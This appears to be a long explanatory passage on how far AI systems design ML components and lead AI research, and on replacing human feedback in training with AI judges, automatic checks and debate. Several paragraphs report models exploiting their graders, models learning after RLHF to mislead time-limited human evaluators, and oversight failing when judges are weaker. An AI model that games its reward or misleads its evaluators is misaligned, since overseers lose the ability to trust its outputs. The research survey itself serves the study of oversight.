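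Reinforcement learning on long tasks can have an effect similar to meta-learning, even when nobody calls it that. Suppose a coding agent spends 15 steps finding out how an unfamiliar program works and 5 steps repairing it, and receives a reward only if the program then passes its tests. Training makes the useful early steps more likely, although they received no reward themselves. Over thousands of different programs, this process rewards the agent for learning about each new one. The developers may have wanted only working code, so this falls somewhere between deliberate meta-learning and a by-product.

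*Agentic Large Language Models* defines meta-learning much more broadly. It counts the ordinary training pipeline as "a static form of metalearning", in which the choices developers make between training phases are the outer loop. Almost every current language model would involve meta-learning under this definition, so it is too broad to help much in predicting whether developers will keep using objectives that reward adaptation.

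### Components found by search

Neural networks need a non-linear function between their layers, called an activation function, because otherwise a stack of layers could do no more than a single one. For years the usual choice was ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017), Ramachandran, Zoph and Le ran an automated search that combined simple mathematical operations into new functions and tested them in small image classifiers. The best of these was Swish:

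$$\mathrm{Swish}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-\beta x}}$$

With $\beta$ at its usual value of 1, Swish turns 2 into 1.76 and −1 into −0.27, where ReLU gives 2 and 0. Replacing ReLU with Swish raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 percentage points in one network and 0.6 in another. But Hendrycks and Gimpel had already described the version with $\beta = 1$ in 2016, and Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya had used it in reinforcement learning early in 2017. PyTorch, a popular software library for neural networks, calls it SiLU, the name from that earlier work.

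Swish reached language models through the SwiGLU layer, which Noam Shazeer introduced in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). In a gated layer, one transformation of the input controls how much of another passes through:

$$\mathrm{SwiGLU}(x) = \big(\mathrm{Swish}(xW) \otimes xV\big)W_2$$

Here $W$, $V$ and $W_2$ are matrices of weights, and $\otimes$ multiplies two lists of numbers item by item. Meta used SwiGLU throughout the Llama models, and many other developers have adopted it. Shazeer's experiments suggest that the search deserves little of the credit. He trained models of equal size with different activation functions, with and without the gate, and measured their log loss on new text (lower is better):

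| Activation function | Ordinary layer | Gated layer |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.633 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 1.636 |
| None | not tested | 1.648 |

Adding the gate, which people designed, to a Swish layer lowered the loss by 0.047. Using Swish instead of no activation function in a gated layer lowered the loss by only 0.012, and GELU, which people also designed, did just as well. A developer who replaced Swish with GELU would probably lose nothing, so the popularity of SwiGLU is weak evidence that large models need machine-designed parts.

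Architecture search, which automatically chooses how to arrange a network's layers, produced a larger measured gain. In *EfficientNet*, Tan and Le (2019) used a search to find a small image network that balanced accuracy against computation, then enlarged it with a rule they devised themselves. Each step multiplies the network's depth by 1.2, its width by 1.1 and the image resolution by 1.15, roughly doubling the computation. The largest version scored 84.3% on ImageNet with 66 million parameters, while the best earlier network of its kind needed 557 million for the same accuracy.

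Clune's evidence for machine-designed architectures comes from about the same time, and the trend he expected did not continue in large models. From 2020, researchers adapted the transformer, which people had designed for language, to images and got better results when they had enough data. In 2022, *A ConvNet for the 2020s* showed that an older image network could also compete with transformers after being modernised by hand. EfficientNets remain useful where computing power is limited, but developers of large language models generally start with a transformer and modify it themselves.

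Search is still used, in a narrower role, to make finished models cheaper to run. For its Llama-Nemotron models (2025), NVIDIA reduced a Llama model from 70 billion parameters to 49 billion by searching for layers where it could remove attention or narrow other parts. It then trained the smaller model to recover the lost quality. This is more economical than designing a model from nothing, because the search starts from trained parts and the saving recurs every time someone uses the model. Engineers still decide which replacements the search may consider.

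### Update rules in disclosed models

The clearest case of a machine-designed training rule in practical use is Lion. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Chen, Liang and colleagues evolved short programs, kept those that trained small models well, and tested the survivors on larger tasks. People then simplified the winning program into these three lines:

$$c = \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g$$

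$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(\mathrm{sign}(c) + \lambda\theta)$$

$$m \leftarrow \beta_2 m + (1-\beta_2)g$$

The current gradient is $g$, and $m$ is a running average of past gradients. Lion mixes the two, keeps only the sign of the result, and moves every weight $\theta$ by the same amount $\eta$ in the opposite direction. A mixed gradient of 0.001 causes as large a step as one of 3. The term $\lambda\theta$ also shrinks each weight slightly. AdamW, the version of Adam that most developers use, scales each step using a running estimate of the gradient's size, so it stores two numbers per weight while Lion stores one. At four bytes per number, Lion would save 280 gigabytes of memory in training a model with 70 billion parameters.

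Chen and colleagues reported that Lion raised ImageNet accuracy by up to two percentage points and, on one large image collection, reduced pretraining compute by up to a factor of five. On language models, it performed about as well as Adam or somewhat better. Google used Lion in a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements, and MosaicML trained its language model MPT-7B with it in 2023. A machine-designed update rule can therefore work outside the experiment that produced it. Lion also resembles earlier rules that people had designed around the sign of the gradient, so the search didn't have to find a very different kind of rule.

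Most developers of language models have not followed MosaicML. Ai2 trained OLMo 2 (2025) with AdamW. That same year, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Zhipu replaced AdamW for most of the weights in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, but they used forms of Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues designed in 2024.

Muon updates each matrix of weights as a whole. Any matrix can be broken into separate directions, each with a strength. If an averaged gradient has strengths of 10 and 0.1 in two directions, an ordinary step moves the weights 100 times as far in the first direction as in the second. Muon uses a short series of matrix multiplications to make the strengths roughly equal, so that the weaker direction also contributes to learning.

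*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes how a small developer chose the optimizer for a family of open Portuguese models. The team first compared AdamW alone with a mixture of AdamW and Muon on about 25 billion tokens. The gradient's size varied less with the mixture (0.077 on their measure, against 0.191), so they used Muon for the attention and feed-forward weights and AdamW for the rest. Smoother training is useful, but this comparison does not establish that Muon produced a better final model.

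Broader comparisons support Muon, though its advantage may shrink with scale. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) cites two benchmark studies that rank Muon among the strongest rules after careful tuning. One of them, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that the best rules of Muon's general type were about 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* also proposes two human-designed variants that, under the *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* protocol, improved on Muon at every size tested, from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Any machine-designed rule now has to beat these rules as well as AdamW.

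Existing models give developers another reason to keep their current update rule. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) confirms that fine-tuning with Muon works less well on models pretrained with Adam, and vice versa. The mismatch seems to disrupt what the model learned in pretraining. LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, largely avoided the problem. A machine-designed rule might face the same difficulty, which would slow its adoption even if it were better for training new models from scratch.

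Lion's limited success shows that publishing a good training rule is not enough to displace the standard one, but it doesn't prove that people write better rules than machines. Learned optimizers and DiscoRL, a machine-discovered reinforcement learning rule, are still mainly experimental.

### Faster software around the model

Google DeepMind's AlphaDev learned to write low-level computer instructions by reinforcement learning, treating the task as a game. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes an AlphaDev routine that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions, one fewer than the human version. The human version compared all three values to find the smallest, but comparing the first two was enough because an earlier step had already guaranteed that the second was no larger than the third.

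AlphaDev's sorting routines replaced human-written ones in a standard library for C++, a programming language used in much ordinary software. They were up to 70% faster for lists of five items and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000. Programs built with that version of the library keep the routines even if the library later changes, so AlphaDev's code will probably remain in use for years. The code has almost no bearing on how AI models learn, because sorting is not a training rule or a part of the model.

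AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, is more closely connected to AI development. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the next round builds on the best versions. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also made one kernel, a small, frequently used piece of code, 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

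A kernel that runs 23% faster needs about 19% less time. Since this shortened training by 1%, the kernel must have taken around 5% of the total time. Even if AlphaEvolve had made it infinitely fast, training time would have fallen by only about 5%. On a run that costs $100 million, though, a 1% saving is $1 million, and the next run can reuse the improvement.

Google has continued to use the system. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes it as "a core component of our infrastructure", but gives no newer figures for the data centres or Gemini. AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit that engineers built into Google's next AI chips. In two days it also found more efficient rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory, a task that had previously taken months. Google also reports that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of Klarna's largest transformer models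 and improve the model's quality.

All these figures come from Google, which now sells access to AlphaEvolve. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for customers, and Google made the service generally available in July 2026. Google can probably measure savings in its own data centres more easily than the effects of a new training method, but outsiders cannot check the comparisons.

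The kernel improvement also differs from a new update rule because it performs the same calculation as the old code in less time, so Gemini should learn essentially the same things from its data. Speed is easy to measure, and Google DeepMind (2025) recommended AlphaEvolve especially for problems where developers can measure progress clearly. Developers have to train models with a new update rule to evaluate it, and results from small models may be misleading. Machine-designed infrastructure could therefore become routine well before machine-designed learning rules do. Engineers could use a lot of this infrastructure to build a general AI system that still learns with AdamW or Muon.

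### Code that AI writes and research that it leads

AI systems now write much of the code behind new models, but writing code is different from designing algorithms. An AI system that correctly implements AdamW, for example, hasn't designed an optimizer. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The true share is probably higher, because Anthropic's attribution method misses some of Claude's work and counts automatically generated files as not written by Claude. The figure doesn't measure how many of the ideas in the code were Claude's.

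Anthropic's engineers also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason is that engineers also spend time on work other than writing code. If writing code had taken 57% of their time and became eight times as fast, while everything else stayed the same, they would do the whole job only twice as fast. Thomas Kwa argued in a July 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that the eightfold increase plausibly means individual researchers are more than twice as productive.

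One of Anthropic's regular tests, which is closer to algorithm design, gives Claude code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. As with AlphaEvolve's kernel, Claude is improving speed on a task for which someone else has already defined a correct result.

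In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure research as well as code, and estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude leads a task when it can complete most of it from a broad instruction under human supervision. Claude collaborated closely on or led more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, sorted them into categories, and had Claude models investigate and grade how much of the work AI did.

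Anthropic reported the 26% figure itself, and its own models did the grading. The figure also depends on a threshold, so if many tasks were just below the "leads" level in February, a modest improvement could have moved all of them above it by August. Leading a task also doesn't require inventing a method. Running a long series of experiments that a researcher has already planned could qualify.

Anthropic's evidence suggests that a gap remains in models' research judgement. Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments that were unfavourable to the humans, when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and another Claude model judged that Mythos Preview suggested a better next step in 64% of them. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

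Even with this much AI involvement, Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its work significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In a later outside review, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing staff. Its main estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that Anthropic's models had improved on a benchmark index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

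These two findings are more compatible than they look, because METR compared progress with an earlier period, not with what Anthropic could have done without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration to AI but warned that this share was very uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses of the benchmarks and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories.

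Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls in October, they estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with Anthropic's best internal model as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions. People can also work much faster on individual tasks while the company as a whole waits for computing power or human review.

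Most of the acceleration seems to come from AI assisting human researchers. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarises METR's conclusion that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". This fits the published record, in which machines have designed faster kernels and a few components but people still design the main update rules.

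Outsiders cannot tell whether the record inside closed laboratories is the same. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish said that publishing what drives the speed-up might give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster. A laboratory that had found a better update rule by machine would have the same reason to hide it, so the absence of such a rule from public documents is weak evidence that none exists. The choices of open developers are more informative. They could have used Lion for free, but those that replaced AdamW mostly chose Muon.

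## Experiments that replace human feedback with other signals

The public record shows which parts of RLHF developers have kept, but not what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Experiments can test this more directly because researchers can change one part of the training and compare the resulting models. They have tried training models without reinforcement learning, without human judges and, on some tasks, without any judge.

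### Training without reinforcement learning

DPO, which Meta used for Llama 3, treats the model's own probabilities as an implied reward and fits them directly to people's recorded choices. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also worked out what each training step does. When people chose $A$ over $B$, the step raises the probability of $A$ and lowers that of $B$, with a strength proportional to

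$$\sigma\big(\hat r(B) - \hat r(A)\big), \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

If the model's implied reward is already three points higher for $A$, this factor is 0.05. If it is one point higher for $B$, the factor is 0.73, so training concentrates on the pairs the model still gets wrong. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions.

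Later comparisons were less favourable to DPO. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used both methods to train a 13-billion-parameter model on the same five preference datasets. Across 11 tests, PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness.

The choice of preference data mattered much more than the choice of method. The model averaged 56.8 before any preference training and between 51.5 and 61.0 after DPO, depending on the dataset. The two worst datasets came from volunteers on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare anonymous chatbots. Training on their choices cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with one dataset and 58.1 with the other, so human preference data can make a model worse.

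Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found a much larger gap between PPO and DPO on competitive programming. Their 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 programs for each problem and submitted ten. It solved 15.2% of the test problems before either method, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO, which made it write meaningless code. PPO trained the model on its own attempts, while DPO trained it on programs already in the dataset.

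A small example from the same paper shows how DPO can go wrong. Suppose the original model writes $A$ and $B$ with probability 0.5 each and never writes $C$, and the only recorded comparison favours $A$ over $B$. DPO's training error is lowest whenever the probability of $B$ is zero. A model that writes $A$ 10% of the time and $C$ 90% of the time meets that condition, although nobody has judged $C$. PPO's drift penalty rules this out because it becomes infinite if the model starts writing something the original never would.

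PPO also needs careful tuning. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, PPO with small batches reduced the model's success rate on introductory programming problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Larger batches and two other changes raised it to 44.4%. Researchers who tried only the first setting would have concluded that PPO was harmful, so differences in tuning may explain some of the disagreement between studies.

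Most of PPO's advantage seems to come from training on the model's current outputs. *Humanline* (2025) summarises earlier work in which DPO closed much of the gap when it used fresh samples, while PPO on fixed data did about as well as ordinary DPO. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), DPO with refreshed samples beat fixed-data DPO by a wide margin on tasks with automatic checks and on open-ended ones. The gap may also shrink as models grow. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models to judge computer code and compared fixed-data DPO with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a simpler relative of PPO. GRPO led by 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.65 at 14 billion.

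New outputs need new labels, though, and people can't compare outputs at every step of training. Unless an automatic check can label them, a developer needs a reward model or an AI judge, which brings back the second step of RLHF. DPO therefore shows that developers can often drop the reinforcement learning with a modest loss in performance, at least outside difficult programming. DPO still depends completely on preference data, so it isn't evidence that developers can do without that data.

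### Replacing the human judge

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large test of AI feedback. Anthropic's researchers wanted to train a harmless model without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The model criticised each of its answers using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, then rewrote the answer. The researchers trained a new model to imitate the rewritten answers.

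That model then wrote pairs of answers, and a separate AI judge picked the one that better fitted a principle. About 183,000 of these choices were used to train a reward model, and the rest of the process was ordinary RLHF. Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for harmlessness, at a similar level of helpfulness.

The experiment removed human labels for harmlessness only. The reward model also learned from about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness. In the simpler version of the method, the judge was a model that had only learned to predict text. It had evidently learned a good deal from ordinary text about which answers people consider harmful, which supports the by-product case. In another version, the judge reasoned before choosing and had been trained with RLHF.

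Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made a more direct comparison. They trained one reward model on human choices and another on choices by a large Google model, PaLM 2 L, then used each to train a much smaller model. Human evaluators judged the results:

| Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
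| Replies judged harmless | 76% | 88% |

When evaluators compared the two kinds of summary directly, they chose each about half the time. Some of the benefit of AI labels could have come from learning from a larger model, so Lee and colleagues also tried a judge the same size as the model being trained. People still preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time.

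Ivison and colleagues' data point the same way but are harder to interpret. On one collection of prompts, their model averaged 56.2 after training on human labels and 56.9 after training on GPT-4's. But there were twice as many GPT-4 labels, and both scores were close to the model's starting 56.8. The best dataset with AI judgements reached 61.0, against 58.1 for the best with human judgements, but the two also differed in their prompts and answers.

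How people judge may matter more than how many judgements they make. A set of 9,270 human-labelled examples with separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness did almost as well as a set of 158,530 with only an overall choice (58.0 versus 58.1).

Other researchers have divided the labelling between people and AI. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda, Wang and colleagues trained a system to decide which comparisons to send to people. On a standard test, reward models trained on the resulting mix of labels beat those trained on only human or only AI labels by 7 to 13%. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. In *RLTHF* (2025), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues had an AI model label everything and people correct the labels most likely to be wrong. This matched full human labelling on summaries and dialogue with 6 to 7% of the human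 effort.

A method that uses only a few per cent of the original human labour still relies on human feedback in the strict sense. Even when AI supplies every label, people write the principles it follows, and human preferences may have shaped the model that does the judging. The comparisons show that new human labels are largely unnecessary for summaries and everyday conversation, where a capable judge was trained on plenty of human opinion. The comparisons don't cover tasks on which human opinion is scarce.

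### Rewards from automatic checks

Some tasks need no judge at all. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from the text predictor behind its V3 model, with one reward for a correct final answer and another for setting out its reasoning in the required format. It used GRPO, which has the model write a group of answers to each prompt and gives answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, the training signal

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_n)}$$

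If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets a signal of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

DeepSeek originally reported that R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, a demanding mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. The model also learned to write longer solutions and recheck its steps, without demonstrations or human comparisons. This is strong evidence that a system can become much better at mathematics and programming without RLHF. But R1-Zero's writing was hard to read, and checking the final answer cannot correct that. DeepSeek has also acknowledged that its pretraining text included web pages with answers from OpenAI's models, so human preferences may have indirectly influenced even R1-Zero.

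A sparse reward works only if the model sometimes succeeds by itself. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rewarding models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that initially produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time made no progress for some 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably. A smaller model that started at 0.5% never learned. In a group of eight answers, those rates give a 25% and a 4% chance of at least one success. The paper also found that models could learn even behaviour they almost never produced if the reward gave partial credit for getting closer. Giving partial credit requires knowing what counts as closer, which is easy for a quotation but hard for a new scientific theory.

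A rising score doesn't prove that the reward taught the model anything. In 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues reported that random rewards improved the mathematics performance of one family of Chinese models, Qwen2.5-Math. Clay and colleagues attribute this to the choice of prompts. If a model usually answers a narrow set of mathematics problems correctly, random rewards will go to more right answers than wrong ones, so the model may improve. On a broad set of prompts, random rewards made models less certain and less capable. R1-Zero's gain is probably too large to be explained this way, but smaller gains need checking against a random reward and on more than one family of models.

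### Rubrics and unreliable judges

Rubric rewards extend this approach to tasks without a single right answer. Each criterion has a positive or negative weight $w_j$, and the AI judge decides whether the answer meets it ($v_j = 1$) or not ($v_j = 0$). The reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking how long the symptoms have lasted and −4 for suggesting a dangerous dose. An answer that only advises emergency care scores 5/8, or 0.63. If it also suggests the dangerous dose, it scores 1/8, or 0.13.

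The judge will make mistakes, and researchers have tested how much they matter. In an April 2026 experiment, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye randomly reversed the results of software tests. Reversing up to 20% of them changed final performance by only about one point. With 20% reversed, correct programs earn 0.8 on average and incorrect ones 0.2, so the reward still favours correct programs, but less strongly. However, Zhu and Kang dispute such robustness in their March 2026 paper, *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

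Real judges don't make their mistakes at random. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using rubrics and a range of AI judges. Three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then graded the results. Training with one inexpensive judge, Gemma 4 26B, produced 95% of the improvement achieved with the best judge tested in each setting. On a sample of medical tasks, Gemma cost $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133.20 for Opus 4.6.

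Agreement with the leading models did not reliably predict which judge would train the best model. Two judges can make the same number of mistakes and still differ greatly in how easily a model can learn to exploit them. On the difficult medical questions, Gemma 4 26B had an agreement score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect, and it trained one of the best models. Qwen3 8B had about the same score, but when it judged a copy of itself, the trained model got worse. A weaker judge, with a score of 0.54, also made the smallest model worse.

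These findings apply to three professional fields in which experts had already written detailed criteria. The leading models that graded the results could also share biases with the cheaper judges. Two human specialists checked 50 of Opus 4.6's medical verdicts and found no errors. This is reassuring, but the sample is very small. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues did not specifically test whether the trained models had learned to exploit their judges, but they cite another 2026 study in which models did.

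### Fewer judgements with more in them

In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of training with written feedback, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe preference training as the most compressed form of verbal judgement. If experts explained their judgements instead of only stating preferences, a developer might need far fewer judgements.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this idea on short stories and on plans for AI safety experiments. They used a strong model, Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.5, in place of the human expert. A weaker model did the task, and a copy of it graded the results during training. The researchers periodically collected the strong model's written criticism of the weaker model's latest work and used it to improve the grader.

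When the expert graded every story directly, the scores rose by 39 points out of 100, but this took roughly 150,000 gradings. The untrained grader produced only 8% of that gain before the model began to exploit the grader. Adding a rubric based on the expert's criticism to the grader's prompt raised this to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert gradings. Fine-tuning the grader on the criticism produced about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer expert gradings, and the full gain with 3 times fewer.

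These savings would matter a lot with human graders. If an expert took ten minutes to grade each story, 150,000 gradings would take 25,000 hours, and a twentieth of them would take 1,250 hours. For the experiment plans, fine-tuning achieved the full gain with a tenth of the expert gradings, but the rubric did no better than the untrained grader.

A grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores began to fail within 200 training steps after every update, while one trained only on the expert's written explanations did as well as one trained on both. This suggests that the conventional reward model discards the most useful part of an expert's judgement. The savings could be quite different with people, because Claude is probably more consistent than a group of human experts and doesn't get tired. Ye and Benton also studied only two tasks and ran each method once or twice.

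Users also give written feedback without being asked, whenever they complain or request a change. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, used these replies to train models without labellers or a reward model. For each token $y_i$ of an answer, they compared the model's original probability with the probability it would give after seeing the user's next message, $o$:

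$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

In one of their examples, a user asks for a plain yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. Suppose the model originally gave the first unwanted word a probability of 0.5 and would give it 0.05 after reading the complaint. The signal is $\log(0.05/0.5)$, or −2.3, so training makes the word less likely. If the user changes the subject instead, the two probabilities are similar and training changes little. The method is on-policy distillation in which the same model is both teacher and student, but only the teacher has read the user's reply.

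The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations, chosen because the users' replies contained feedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an AI judge compares answers, Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% and Qwen3-4B from 37.9% to 46.1%. On difficult technical prompts, Qwen3-4B fell from 9.0% to 7.8%. Two versions of a third model gained about a point or less. Training on randomly chosen conversations still improved Qwen3-8B slightly on AlpacaEval, but made it slightly worse at the technical prompts.

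The method also adapted models to individual users' tastes within about 50 exchanges, but other AI models simulated those users. A real user might reward flattery or push the model towards unsafe behaviour, and Kleine Buening and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish such messages from legitimate feedback. The results so far support using replies to supplement existing post-training, because most of the models that improved had already been through some kind of preference training.

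### How far training can push a reward model

Replacing people with a learned score is safe only if training stops before the model exploits that score too far. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this with a 6-billion-parameter reward model standing in for people. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large one. They then trained a language model to score well on the smaller models and tracked its score on the large one, which they treated as the true score.

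They measured how far the model had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed the curve

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

and for generating many answers and keeping the best one, it followed

$$R_{\mathrm{best}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes how useful the reward model is at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly that usefulness declines during training. Both differ between the two methods. (This $\beta$ is not the drift penalty.) If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.4 for reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at about 1.8, when $d$ is 4.5 and the divergence is 20. If training continues to a divergence of about 148, the whole gain disappears, although the reward model's own score may still be rising.

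Larger reward models and more training data both gave higher peaks. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A drift penalty did not raise the true score that the model could reach at a given divergence, so it had much the same effect as stopping earlier. Ye and Benton's experiments show the other remedy, which is to stop, collect new judgements and correct the grader.

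Gao and colleagues used a model as the source of truth, so their experiment measured how badly a reward model copies its judge, not how often the judge is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied judges' errors with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. After RLHF, evaluators with limited time were more likely to approve a model's answers, but the answers were not correct more often. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about long texts and 18% on programming. A reward model that copied these evaluators more accurately would not have helped, so developers have a reason to replace unaided human feedback on such tasks even when they can afford plenty of it.

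### Supervising a model that knows more than its judge

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a strong model could learn from a supervisor less capable than itself. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a larger model on those labels. They measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

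$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the large model's performance when it learns from correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 76% and the ceiling is 80%, then the student has recovered 80% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

When trained on labels from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, GPT-4 recovered close to 80% of the gap on language tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. This required an extra training term that favored GPT-4's own confident answers when they disagreed with the labels. When the task was to predict which chatbot answer people would prefer, simple training on the weak labels recovered only about 10% of the gap, and rarely more than 20%. A strong model may already be able to judge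 whether one sentence follows from another and need the labels only to indicate the task. It seems less able to infer people's preferences from weak labels, which is a problem for any plan to supervise advanced systems with weaker reward models.

Burns and colleagues point out that their results may be too optimistic for two reasons. The strong models had already learned from text by people who could do these tasks, and human mistakes may be easier for future models to imitate than a small model's mistakes.

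Debate is instead meant to make the judge more accurate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model read a story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with debate, compared with 60% without any help. Debate raised the accuracy of weaker AI judges from 48% to 76%.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on more kinds of task, using only AI judges. Debate consistently beat advice from a single model assigned to argue for a random answer. When the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, debate also beat having the judge answer alone. Results were mixed on mathematics, logic and other tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. This is less encouraging for general AI systems, which may often be better than their judges at reasoning,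 not just better informed.

Two later works add to these doubts. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) rated models as overseers and opponents with a version of chess's Elo system. With the overseer 400 points weaker, a gap at which the weaker player in chess would expect to score about 9%, the researchers estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and 10.0% of the time in finding hidden flaws in code. The survey by Tayal and colleagues covers a different use of debate, in which AI models criticise one another's answers without a human judge. It reports that this helps only when the models are really different, and that current methods don't consistently beat simpler ones that use a single model.

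Khan, Kenton and Engels, each with colleagues, tested whether a judge reaches better verdicts. None of them trained an assistant on those verdicts and compared it with one trained by ordinary RLHF, so the benefit of debate as a training method remains unproven.

### What still depends on people

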